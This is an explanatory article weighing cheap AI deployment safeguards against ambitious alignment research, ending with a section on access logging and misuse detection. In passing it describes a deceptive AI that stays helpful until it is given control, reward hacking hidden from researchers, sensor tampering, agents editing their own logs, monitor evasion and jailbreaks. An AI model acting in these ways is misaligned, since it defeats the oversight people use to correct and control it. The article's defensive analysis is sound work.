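# Low-cost safety measures in AI deployment compared with ambitious safety research

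## What is being compared

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether through accident, abuse or behaviour their makers did not intend. Companies and other organisations that build or use AI models can spend money on low-cost measures or on research bets. Low-cost measures are established practices, used in building or running an AI system, that need little money and no scientific breakthrough. Research bets are research programmes that could bring large benefits but have a substantial chance of yielding nothing usable. Governments and charitable foundations face the same choice when they make grants. The question is which of the two should get the next dollar of a fixed budget.

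*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a synthesis with more than 100 contributors, can be used to support either low-cost measures or ambitious research. In it, Casper and Mindermann (2026) judge that established methods could probably have prevented some recent AI incidents, but that the science does not yet adequately cover some severe risks. These judgments can both be true, but a funder still has to choose which approach gets the last dollar.

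### Five cheap practices

**Access logging** means recording who used an AI system, when they used it, and what the system did. If a company's coding assistant deletes a folder overnight, an engineer can use the log to find the command that deleted it and the account that was using the assistant.

A **rate limit** caps how much one account or program may use a service in a given time. A limit of sixty requests a minute is plenty for a person typing questions but seriously hampers someone running an automated scam.

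A **default setting** is the option that applies when nobody makes a choice. OpenAI's coding tool Codex, for example, starts with network access off and can edit files only in the active workspace.

**Data hygiene** means removing harmful, private, duplicated, corrupted or test material from data before training a model on it. For example, a developer might delete instructions for making biological weapons. Test material is the questions the developer will later use to evaluate the model, and it is removed because a model that has memorised the answers will score misleadingly well.

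**Incident reporting** means telling a regulator, an industry body or other companies when a system has caused harm, or could have but did not (a near miss). Rival aircraft manufacturers already pool their accident data, and Casper and Mindermann use them as the model for AI companies.

### Four research bets

Much of the research concerns alignment, which in practice usually means getting an AI system to behave as its developers intend.

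**Interpretability** is research into what happens inside a model when it produces an output. A researcher might look for an internal pattern that appears when the model's answer is deceptive, then check for it while the model is running.

**Scalable oversight** is research into supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. In one proposal, two capable systems debate a question in front of a weaker judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's errors.

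The third bet is on **AI systems that do alignment research**. Such a system might propose a training method that makes a chatbot less inclined to flatter its users, run the experiment and write up the result. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that if AI speeds up AI development, human researchers may have very little calendar time to notice and fix new problems, so AI may need to take on more of the safety work too. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people can.)

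The fourth is on **mathematical guarantees of safe behaviour**. Engineers already put numerical bounds on the chance that a jet engine fails, and some researchers want the same for AI. A modest goal is to prove that the software confining an AI system never lets it open a network connection. Proving how a leading model will behave is much harder, and Casper and Mindermann say that current methods cannot give strong assurances of that kind. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind doubt that approaches with robust theoretical guarantees will be ready in time, and prefer rougher methods that a company can apply quickly.

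The two lists overlap. Deleting duplicates from a dataset is routine, but finding out which documents give a model a dangerous skill is research, and the experiments can be slow, expensive and error-prone. Conversely, some developers already use interpretability to supplement their tests of new models. The comparison is therefore between typical members of each list.

### From training to use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of a general-purpose AI system into six stages. Developers first collect and clean data. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. They then combine it with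 other components to make a product, deploy the product, and finally monitor and update it.

Data hygiene belongs to the first stage. It is much easier to do before pre-training than after, because deleting bad material from the dataset afterwards does not remove it from the model. The other four practices come towards the end, and a company can often change a rate limit or a default setting in a product that is already on sale.

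Deployment means the use of a model by the public, by customers or by the company that built it. Developers use their most capable models inside the company first, and outsiders can see little of what those models do internally.

A model on its own only turns inputs into outputs. An agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a browser or a command line, over many steps. What makes this possible is the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and permissions. (Many researchers call it "scaffolding".) Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug:

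1. The harness passes the model the request, together with a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. It might include "do not touch the customer database".
2. The model produces a command, such as one to open a file.
3. The harness checks whether its permissions allow the command, runs it, and passes the result back to the model.
4. The model produces another command, and the loop continues until the task is finished or something stops it.

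A model may fail to follow an instruction in its system prompt, so a permission enforced by the harness is a stronger safeguard, at least if the engineers built it properly. A sandbox, which is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from reaching other systems, is stronger still. Casper and Mindermann cite Anthropic's guidance for its own coding agent, which calls for isolating both the files and the network because an agent under an attacker's control could use whichever one is open to get around the restrictions on the other.

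This division of labour affects who can spend the dollar. Only the developer can clean the training data, but a hospital or bank that runs an agent on its own machines decides what the agent can access. A developer's careful defaults will not help much if the customer switches them off to save time.

### Three kinds of risk

Accidents are harms that nobody intended and that the system gave no sign of "knowing" about. Shah and colleagues give the example of an agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately uses the system to cause, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The remaining kind, misalignment, is a model acting against its operators' wishes. The system causes harm that its developer did not intend, and in some sense has the information to tell that it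 is doing so, as when a model gives a convincing answer that its internal workings mark as false. Shah and colleagues use "know" very broadly, and their definition does not require anything like malice.

They also list a fourth group, structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault. These risks mostly call for new norms or institutions, and access logs or interpretability projects will do little about them.

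The best use of money may differ among the three kinds, so it makes sense to keep them apart. Accidents involve no adversary, and Shah and colleagues think ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, can drastically reduce them. If they are right, low-cost practices look very strong against accidents. People who misuse a system, however, adapt to the measures against them. An attacker who meets a rate limit on one account can open ten more, so the value of the measure depends on how much trouble it causes a determined person.

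Ambitious research has its clearest purpose in addressing misalignment, since logging a model's behavior cannot give it the right goals. But low-cost measures have a place here too. In case alignment fails, Shah and colleagues propose treating the model as an untrusted insider, with safeguards that include access control and monitoring.

Progress against one risk can also make another worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A model that reliably does what people ask is also more useful to people who want to cause serious harm. They think some alignment methods could in principle avoid this problem. If they are right, a funder cannot judge research only by how much it reduces the risk of misalignment.

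People also disagree about how much weight each risk deserves. Shah and colleagues leave accidents out of their plan because they consider only harms large enough to damage humanity significantly, and they think accidents are much less likely to cause harm on that scale. Someone who also cares about deleted databases and bad medical advice would include accidents, and would therefore value the low-cost measures more.

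### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

A common first test for where to put money has three parts. Importance is how much better the world would be if the whole problem went away. Tractability is how readily extra effort makes progress on it. Neglectedness is how little money or labour already goes into it. Holden Karnofsky developed the test around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and Owen Cotton-Barratt put it into quantitative form in 2014, according to *ITN framework*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum. In that form the three factors multiply:

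$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{share of problem solved}} \times \frac{\text{share of problem solved}}{\text{\% increase in resources}} \times \frac{\text{\% increase in resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}$$

The middle terms cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar. As an invented example, suppose a problem causes $1 billion of harm, the world spends $10 million on it, and a 10% increase in spending would solve 0.5% of it. An extra $1 million would then prevent $5 million of harm, or $5 per dollar. If the world already spent $100 million and the other figures stayed the same, an extra dollar would prevent 50 cents of harm.

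Wiblin (2016), in *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care*, warned that people using the test count one fact several times. A neglected problem scores well on neglectedness, then on importance because it remains serious, then on tractability because nobody has yet tried the promising approaches. The test also depends on each extra dollar achieving less than the one before. A research programme that delivers nothing until it succeeds does not obviously fit that pattern, although a funder who has no idea how hard the problem is might still expect returns to fall smoothly on average.

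*There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* (Linsefors, 2023) proposes judging neglectedness solution by solution, which is the most useful amendment for this comparison. AI safety as a whole might attract plenty of money while hardly anyone pays for a shared incident database. A commenter on the post fairly warned that a solution in a busy field may be neglected for a reason. Low spending on cheap practices also proves very little, because they would cost little even if widely adopted. Their neglectedness depends on how many organisations should have them but do not.

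*A cause can be too neglected* points out that people entering an empty field must build knowledge from scratch, with no experienced colleagues to learn from. This counts against the more exotic research projects. Logging and rate limits draw on decades of practice in computer security, though much less of that practice concerns AI agents.

A safety measure can look more effective than it is if relative risk reduction is confused with absolute, or average value with marginal. Relative risk reduction is the proportion of a risk that a measure removes, and absolute risk reduction is the number of percentage points it removes. Cutting a risk from 0.2% to 0.1% is a 50% relative reduction, but the absolute reduction is only a tenth of that from cutting a risk from 10% to 9%. Average value is the benefit per dollar of everything spent so far, and marginal value is the benefit of the next dollar.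 If the first $1 million spent on logging prevents 50 incidents and the second prevents 2, the average value is 26 incidents prevented per million dollars, while the marginal value of the second million is 2.

Decisions about where to spend the next dollar should be based on the absolute reduction in risk it would cause, compared with what would have happened without it. For example, a grant for logs that a company was about to install anyway does not reduce risk. A full cost-effectiveness calculation would also include the chance that ambitious research fails.

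### What "low-cost" leaves out

The quoted cost of a low-cost safety measure usually covers only setup. Running the measure also takes staff time, and false alarms can take up a lot of it. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one conversation in a thousand. A service with a million conversations a day would get a thousand false alarms daily, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take more than 80 hours of work. The company can hire reviewers or ignore most of the alarms, but ignoring them defeats much of the monitor's purpose.

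Users lose some privacy when an agent's actions are logged, since a useful record of what the agent did may include what its user typed. In its security guidance for agents, as Casper and Mindermann describe it, Google also treats logs as a target for attackers that needs its own protection. User monitoring can obstruct legitimate researchers as well, because probing a model for weaknesses in order to report them looks a lot like probing it in order to exploit them.

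Safety measures can also slow work down. An agent that must ask permission before every step is safer in theory, but its user has to wait, and a person who has approved two hundred harmless steps may not read the next one. OpenAI has suggested giving users a ledger of the agent's actions to inspect. This avoids the delay, but users would learn that the agent had deleted a file only after the deletion.

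Ambitious safety research also carries risks beyond its financial cost. Casper and Mindermann caution that scalable oversight has uses besides safety, and that a company could use it to build systems more capable than people can reliably monitor.

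## Three views on what to fund first

Grantmakers and researchers broadly hold three views on what to fund first: low-cost safety measures in deployment, ambitious safety research, or both together. People don't divide neatly among these views. Holden Karnofsky, who devised the importance, tractability and neglectedness test, has made arguments that support each of them over the past ten years.

### Practice first

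Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and has worked full time since January 2025 at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He is married to Anthropic's president and acknowledges that he is not neutral. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025 and published that October, he says AI companies could take many measures that are cheap, would not make them lose the race, and would make everyone much safer. He thinks it is a shame to neglect these measures "because you're going for the home run".

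His argument starts from competition. He thinks several leading companies do not want to slow down, so they will refuse any very burdensome measure unless a law requires it. A low-cost measure can spread without a law. One company works out how to adopt it without annoying customers, rivals copy it, and legislators can later require what much of the industry already does.

Karnofsky's precedent is an animal welfare campaign that Open Philanthropy funded. Campaigners asked grocers and fast-food companies to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs, at a time when many activists were handing out vegan leaflets or hoping for a ban on factory farming. The pledges came quickly, because the change was cheap and even ten protesters created bad publicity. Karnofsky estimates adherence at about 50%, maybe more, and says this has generally been Open Philanthropy's most successful programme.

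The analogy works better for accidents than for misuse. If half of all companies adopt a measure that stops their agents from deleting customers' files, perhaps half of those deletions stop. But when only half adopt a measure against scammers, the scammers can move to the companies that haven't.

In the interview, Karnofsky favors measurable work over long shots, but this does not imply that he prefers measures such as access logs to research. Many of the 39 projects he would like to see are research, such as training deceptive models in order to study deception, and he says that funders should put a lot of money into alignment research. The projects are all "well-scoped", meaning that someone can be hired to do the work and will find out whether it succeeded.

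Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, come closer to arguing for practice alone. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that one usually cannot ask whether a model is safe without first specifying where and how someone will use it. Their best example is a phishing email that tells an employee that a deadline is near and that she should open the attachment. The text is that of an ordinary office email, and the malicious part is the attachment, which the model never sees. To reliably refuse to write phishing emails, a model would therefore have to refuse to write ordinary emails too.

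They conclude that defences belong mainly at the receiving end of an attack, in mail scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. They call standards for monitoring and reporting misuse a "low-hanging fruit" for anyone who hosts a model. Reviewing an account afterwards is easier than judging each request as it arrives, because an analyst can look at hundreds of queries together and may have the attack itself as evidence.

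O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures make sense inside the model and others in the system or setting around it, so blanket statements do not help. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for AI-generated sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used, and say that their argument applies less strongly to accidents and reward hacking than to misuse.

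This argument is awkward for funders, though, because a mail scanner is not an AI company's safety measure. A funder who followed the argument strictly would give much of any additional money to email providers, hospitals and the firms that sell synthetic DNA, and little to either of the lists compared here.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) is more dismissive of misalignment. It calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further observation or research could settle whether it is. The paper compares it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements resolved the question. It argues that a system that took its orders absurdly literally would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with a big one. The paper regards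 deception by models as an important engineering problem that AI will help to solve.

The asteroid comparison can also be used against them. Astronomers settled the question of YR4 by observing it, which disaster preparation on the ground could not have done. If misalignment is uncertain in the same way, research that shows whether the risk is real could be very valuable, even if the answer is reassuring.

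The argument from small jobs also fails against a system that hides its faults, because its logs and incident reports would contain no sign of them. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky describes an AI whose best strategy is to be as helpful and honest as it can while it waits for people to put it in charge of nearly everything.

Neither Karnofsky nor the Princeton pair has changed position since. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan still prefer resilience (the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm) over government restrictions on which models companies may release. They argue that restrictions gain little time because freely downloadable models trail the best ones by only a few months, and that schools, hospitals and power grids need stronger defences anyway. In the Berkman Klein Center's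 *AI Safety Category Error* (2026), Jeffrey Snover makes the related argument that an AI model is a component and safety has to be built into the system that contains it. *The Factory Gate Fallacy* (2026) disputes the belief that safety work ends once a laboratory has built the model.

In a February 2026 post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky restated that he wants the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". He also worries that Anthropic's focus on preventing the theft of its models may have led it to underinvest in the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that help against all sorts of threats.

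The event that prompted that post shows a weakness in his approach. Anthropic (2026) had just revised its responsible scaling policy, its voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks, and Karnofsky had led the work. The revision dropped many earlier commitments, including a commitment not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi asks to what extent the company broke its promises. Karnofsky defends the change by arguing that the old commitments were unrealistic and distorted the company's work. He may be right, but a company can drop any safety measure it adopted voluntarily, and a funder who pays to develop such measures has to allow for that.

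### Research first

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024) compares most of his field to the drunk in the joke who loses his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because that is where the light is. He argues that most alignment researchers work on easy problems when they should work on the ones that might decide whether humanity survives.

He explains this with some invented newcomers. Alice works on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows even when people's own instruments mislead them. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, realises that she is making no progress, and leaves for policy work. Bob works on debate between AI systems. He gets small but tangible results, so he stays and funders keep paying him. If this happens across a whole field, nearly everyone who remains will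 be working, like Bob, on problems that produce small but tangible results.

Carol also considers Alice's problem, and notices that a system able to tamper with its sensors could make its own failures undetectable, so researchers could no longer learn by trial and error. She wonders whether they could do without the sensors, sees no way to begin, and "flinches" back to something easier, which she will justify afterwards. Wentworth adds that an AI company choosing between two safety thinkers will tend to endorse the one whose theory lets it keep racing.

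Wentworth explains how a field could go wrong but doesn't show that it has. He says that the post mostly takes the charge as given, and he concedes that his selection process would favour easy work even if easy work were the right work. His criticism is also aimed at research, since Bob's subject, debate, is one of the research bets in this comparison. A funder who agreed with Wentworth would look for the few people who can make progress on the hard part, by his estimate people at roughly the level of a physics postdoc, rather than move money from logging to the average alignment team. The funder would have trouble recognising these people, because Wentworth distrusts early tangible results as a signal.

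One reply draws on the experience of Karnofsky, who recalls that around 2016 alignment work was nearly all conceptual and that his own organisation had no idea how its grants in the area were going. Now researchers can try to reduce a model's reward hacking and check whether it falls. Karnofsky grants that the behaviour may have gone "underground", but thinks today's models are unreliable enough for researchers to put some bounds on how much is hidden. Carol's problem arises where researchers can't set such bounds.

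Another argument for research is that a small chance of a large success can be worth more on average than a reliable small gain. Karnofsky himself argued in *Hits-based giving* (Open Philanthropy, 2016) that a philanthropist, like a venture capitalist, can do very well even if most projects fail, because a few enormous successes make up for the rest. Suppose, using invented figures, that $10 million spent on logging would reliably cut the risk of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, while a $10 million research programme has a 2% chance of cutting it by 10 points. The programme would cut the risk by 0.2 points on average, twice as much as the logging. If a funder backs ten such programmes, each succeeding or failing independently, there is an 82% chance that all ten will fail, even though funding them may have been a good decision.

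The comparison depends on the 2% chance of success. At 1% the two options are equal, and at 0.5% logging is twice as good. Nobody can reliably tell a 2% programme from a 0.5% one by its track record, since nearly all programmes of both kinds fail. Looking for hits also doesn't automatically favour research. Karnofsky says the biggest success of the organisation that championed this approach was getting companies to make cheap changes to how they bought eggs.

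Much of the quarrel comes down to the shape of the problem. In his 2026 post Karnofsky rejects the idea of a "logistic success curve", on which the world either gets dramatically better safety measures than anyone is on track for or faces almost certain disaster. Written out, the curve is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-kx}}, \qquad \frac{dP}{dx} = kP(1-P)$$

where *P* is the chance that things go well, *x* is the amount of safety achieved, counted from the point at which the odds are even, and *k* sets how steep the curve is. The second expression is the value of a small improvement. It is largest when *P* is one half, where it equals *k*/4. When *P* is 1% it is about *k*/100, some 25 times smaller.

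Someone who thinks humanity's chance of a good outcome is 1% will therefore see little point in slightly better logs or slightly better research, and will want something large enough to move far up the curve. Karnofsky puts the chance at about 50%, where small steps are worth the most even on the curve he rejects. The two sides may disagree more about how bad the situation is than about logging.

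A related dispute took place in the comments on *Reframing AI safety as a never-ending institutional challenge*, a March 2025 post by Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Casper thinks that if AI causes a catastrophe, the people responsible are very unlikely to have been following what then counted as best safety practice. He bases this on the history of wars and engineering disasters. He points out that nuclear technology already does what its users want, and the remaining danger is that somebody will want to destroy a city. He would put government capacity, transparency and disaster preparedness ahead of technical alignment.

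Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment, agreed in the comments that the chance is low. He did not find this comforting, because he thinks superintelligent AI will probably cause human extinction and that adequate practices for preventing it have yet to be invented, a task that requires research.

Casper's question is less informative than it looks. A funder needs to know how well good practice works, but Casper's probability also depends on how common good practice is. Suppose 100 organisations run powerful AI systems, 5 of them follow good practice, and each of the 100 has the same 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Only one catastrophe in twenty would then come from an organisation that follows good practice, even though the practice made no difference to the risk.

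When Byrnes pressed him, Casper said that people are more likely than not already good enough at alignment. That is a much stronger claim, and it is hard to reconcile with the Singapore Consensus, which found that the science does not yet cover some severe risks. The Consensus was a joint document, though, and he may not have changed his own mind. Another commenter objected that systems far more capable than people will transform institutions within a few decades, so today's institutional problems matter less than a handover to AI that is largely technical. Casper thought it unlikely that ordinary human institutions would lose control, and warned that people can use such reasoning to justify harmful actions.

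Calls for research continue. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, says the urgency of technical progress on alignment "cannot be overstated".

### Paying for both

Byrnes also makes the clearest argument against choosing one over the other. He says that to avoid extinction, people must either never build superintelligence or both develop adequate safety practices and ensure that the relevant parties follow them. He compares this to biosafety level 4, the strictest grade of laboratory containment. Inventing level 4 was not a waste of time, even though some laboratories study dangerous viruses under much weaker precautions. He wants one group to invent the equipment and make it as cheap and easy to use as possible, another to persuade laboratories to use it, and a third to argue against doing some of the experiments at all. He objects to treating the technical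 and non-technical work "as if they were zero-sum".

Casper answered that he does not object to alignment solutions existing, but thinks the leading companies' focus on alignment is out of proportion to its usefulness. His point is about where additional effort helps most, which Byrnes's analogy does not settle. If safety requires both good practices and their adoption, the chance of success is roughly the chance that adequate practices will exist multiplied by the chance that companies will then adopt them. If those chances are 20% and 80%, the overall chance is 16%. Raising the first by ten points adds eight points to the total, while raising the second by ten adds two. When the costs are equal, money should therefore go to whichever is weaker, so the fact that both are necessary is a reason to find the bottleneck, as Wentworth wanted.

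People also defend funding both because different safeguards fail in different ways. Karnofsky asks his listeners to imagine being an AI that wants to take over while three other AIs watch it and someone probes the inside of its "brain" with even moderate success. He thinks the AI would find its cause fairly hopeless. His example combines monitoring, which is ordinary practice at least in its simpler forms, with interpretability research. Shah and colleagues similarly plan to treat a model as an untrusted insider in case alignment fails.

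Suppose that low-cost practices miss 20% of dangerous events and a research-based safeguard used alongside them misses 50%. If their failures are independent, 10% of dangerous events get past both. Improving the practices by ten points cuts this to 5%, while improving the research-based safeguard by ten points cuts it only to 8%. If both improvements cost the same, it is therefore better to fund the safeguard that already works better, though the last few points usually cost the most. But if everything that gets past the practices also gets past the research-based safeguard, 20% get through and the second layer adds nothing. A model that can evade the monitor might well evade the probe too, so funders should want evidence that the failures are independent before they pay for another layer.

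The more persuasive reason to fund both is that research turns into practice.

Karnofsky's favourite example concerns reward hacking. During training, developers tell the model that technically completing the task is all they care about, so a shortcut does not count as disobedience. After deployment, the model's instructions forbid shortcuts. He says this apparently works to some extent. Somebody had to discover the technique, but using it takes a few sentences of text.

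Other discoveries lead to useful safeguards that remain expensive to deploy. Anthropic's researchers developed Constitutional Classifiers, filters that block attempts to get a model's help with chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky's 2026 post describes the work that followed. Engineers had to build the filters into the company's products and keep running costs low. Staff had to deal with customers whose innocent requests were blocked, decide on requests for exemptions, and get the partners who serve the models on other platforms to run the same filters.

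Using safety measures can also help research. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, points out that mature risk management could take decades, and proposes that companies adopt imperfect practices now and revise them often, as they do with their products. Using these practices could be the fastest way to collect the data that rigorous research needs. This is plausible if someone records and shares the results.

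### Where they part

The camps disagree first about how much risk the practices remove. Karnofsky would call a little risk reduction for a little effort "phenomenal", but he is unsure whether even Anthropic's work on resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) was worth the energy it took. Narayanan and Kapoor, who favour monitoring, noted in 2024 that no reliable evidence showed how well it worked, because developers disclosed so little. Counting the scams and file deletions that the practices prevent would help, but it would not persuade Wentworth, who cares about bottlenecks to survival.

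They also disagree about whether the practices will hold against stronger models. Karnofsky hopes they will not need to hold indefinitely. If fairly simple measures can get useful work out of AI systems of about human ability, even a few months of that work could yield the equivalent of millions of person-years, much of it spent on better safeguards. Wentworth lists nearly the same hope among the rationalisations of people who have avoided the hard problem. Narayanan and Kapoor expect defenders to keep several advantages over a deceptive model, including the ability to examine its internals. They add that how useful this is depends partly on investment in interpretability, so their confidence in ordinary engineering depends to some degree on that research succeeding.

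The third point is what research has delivered so far. Karnofsky used to expect little from alignment research and is now very positive about it. Wentworth sees plenty of output but hardly any progress. Casper thinks many of the safety community's past investments, including alignment algorithms, were of doubtful net benefit. They judge success by different standards. Karnofsky counts a technique as a success if it makes this year's models behave better, while Wentworth counts it only if it brings people closer to controlling a superintelligence.

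Finally, they differ on whether companies would pay for the practices anyway, which matters most to outside funders. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to do much to prevent accidents, with regulation filling the gaps. They observe that the cautious Waymo leads the self-driving car companies, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit, and they believe safety helped cause these outcomes. They contrast this with social media, where harms are very hard to trace to a particular product and companies have arguably neglected safety. By that reasoning, a company will pay to stop its agent from deleting a customer's database, since the customer knows whom to blame, but will pay less to stop a fraud whose victim never learns which model wrote the email.

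Anthropic's record suggests that good intentions are not enough either. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models would be less resistant to jailbreaks without something like its scaling policy. He also recounts that right after the company adopted the policy, its security team said it needed more staff to meet the new requirements, and got them.

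## Access logs and monitoring of use

Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in 2024 that evidence on monitoring was lacking. AI companies have since published a good deal about the misuse they find, but the best-documented case of a log exposing an intruder still comes from ordinary email. Logs might reveal harm while it is under way, help people reconstruct it afterwards, or deter people who know their use is recorded. Solid cases support the first two uses, but there is very little evidence of deterrence.

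### What to record

Take the coding agent that deletes a folder overnight. A log good enough to explain the deletion would contain something like this (the entries are invented):

| Field | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Account | j.ortiz | Finding the person responsible, or the owner of a stolen password |
| Time | 3 March, 02:14:07 | Putting events in order |
| Model version | The release installed on 1 March | Checking whether the trouble began with an update |
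| Prompt and output, or a summary | "Tidy up the project folder" | Separating what the user asked for from what the model chose to do |
| Tool calls | The command that deleted the archive | Establishing what happened |
| Permissions used | Write access to the shared drive | Deciding which permission to withdraw |
| Acting agent | File agent, started by a planning agent, for j.ortiz | Tracing the action back to a request |

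The last field matters more as agents start other agents. If they all work under Ortiz's account, the log will show that she deleted the archive even if an agent did it while she was asleep. Giving each agent its own identity and attaching the original request to every action that follows from it would fix this. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US inquiry into a theft of official email, similarly recommends that cloud companies link all the digital tokens that derive from one sign-in and show customers the link in their logs.

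The account recorded in an access log may not identify who used the model. Programs usually connect to a model with an API key, a secret code that works like a password. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who steal these keys partly to avoid being identified, because the logs then show the key's rightful owner.

An agent with broad permissions could also alter its own log, as could an intruder. The harness should therefore send entries to a separate system where the agent can add records but cannot change or delete them. Engineers can make later edits visible by chaining the entries together:

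$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

Here *e<sub>i</sub>* is the new entry, *h<sub>i-1</sub>* is the fingerprint of the log so far, and *H* is a function that turns them into a new fingerprint. Editing entry 500 changes its fingerprint and every one after it. An intruder who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the operator also needs to keep copies of recent fingerprints somewhere else. Chaining also doesn't reveal events that the harness never recorded.

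### The 2023 email intrusion

In May and June 2023 a hacking group with links to the Chinese government broke into mailboxes that Microsoft hosted for 22 organisations, along with more than 500 personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. It had stolen a signing key, which Microsoft used to issue the digital passes that let people into their accounts. Because of a separate flaw, the key opened essentially any mailbox in Microsoft's Exchange Online service.

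Microsoft did not notice the intrusion, but the State Department did because it paid for a premium licence that included a log of access to its mailboxes. Drawing on three years' experience of odd mailbox activity, its security staff had listed the applications that normally read the department's mail and written rules to raise an alert when anything else did. On 16 June, one of these rules, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", went off several times.

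Staff still have to decide what an alert means. Big Yellow Taxi had raised false alarms before, and this activity could have been normal. The staff rated it a moderate event, investigated anyway, and contacted Microsoft the same day. The earliest access the department reported to the FBI was on 13 June, so the log exposed the intruders within days. But the department could not shut them out by itself. They got into six more of its accounts between 21 June and 24 June, when Microsoft invalidated the key.

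The Commerce Department had no premium licence and learned from Microsoft on 23 June that intruders had breached its systems. Microsoft then switched on the detailed log, but it had never collected the earlier entries and could not supply them. It first told the department that the intruders had got in on 21 June, but the date was later put at 6 June, based on other records. British investigators had the same trouble checking Microsoft's account of what had happened to UK victims.

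Microsoft's own records had a worse gap, because no log showed how or when the group stole the key. The company drew up 46 hypotheses and was still investigating them nine months later. It suspected that the theft was connected to a break-in between April and August 2021. If so, a log kept for six months would have been deleted long before anyone knew to look. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended keeping records of access to signing keys for as long as each key is in use and for at least two years after it expires. It also recommended keeping records of access to customers' data for at least six months, at no extra charge.

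US federal agencies no longer pay extra for the expanded logs. In 2024 CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, announced that all civilian agencies using Microsoft's audit service would get them whatever licence they held. Microsoft would switch the logs on automatically and keep them for 180 days by default, up from 90. In January 2025 CISA completed a playbook on how to use them. This guidance was at least as necessary as removing the charge, since the Board had heard that few organisations analysed the mailbox log in any detail and that smaller ones would struggle to.

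This is strong evidence for logging, and the Board says the same log has exposed other intrusions by foreign states. But the Board also lists several routine controls, such as replacing signing keys regularly, that could have prevented the break-in, so the log was valuable partly because cheaper protections had failed. Mailboxes are also easier to monitor than AI models, because only a few programs normally read an organisation's mail, whereas people ask a chatbot for almost anything.

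### What AI companies have found

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how the company handles misuse. Leads come from automated detection, its enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. Investigators then review the activity, try to work out who is behind it, ban the accounts and use what they learn to improve the safeguards.

The published totals for detected misuse are modest. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company disrupted and reported between February 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic examined 832 of the accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those with enough detail to study. One network may use dozens of accounts, so the figures do not show which company catches more misuse.

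Time to detection is harder to establish, and the closest substitute is how long an operation lasted. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who ran a campaign for a month using only stolen API keys. The hacktivist tracked 42 targets, including political parties and media organisations, and broke into at least 14. In another case, criminals used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack further victims.

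These periods are long compared with the speed of the attacks. One intruder went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A weekly log review would help that company work out what it had lost, but would come too late to prevent the loss.

Anthropic had more success against a French advertising agency that used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites. It says it stopped the operation early, before the sites found a real audience. By then the sites had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The agency set them up in mid-2025, and the report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so they had probably been running for some months. They seem to have done little harm, but that may be because hardly anyone wanted to read the articles.

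AI companies have discovered some operations in usage records they already held only after outsiders told them where to look. After a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, Anthropic found a Russian-speaking user producing daily propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian group that used ChatGPT for romance and investment fraud, which OpenAI began to investigate after a lead from WhatsApp.

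One company's records also show only part of an operation. Anthropic can't track propaganda once it leaves Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that the people running such operations may use different AI models at different stages. The request each company sees might look harmless on its own.

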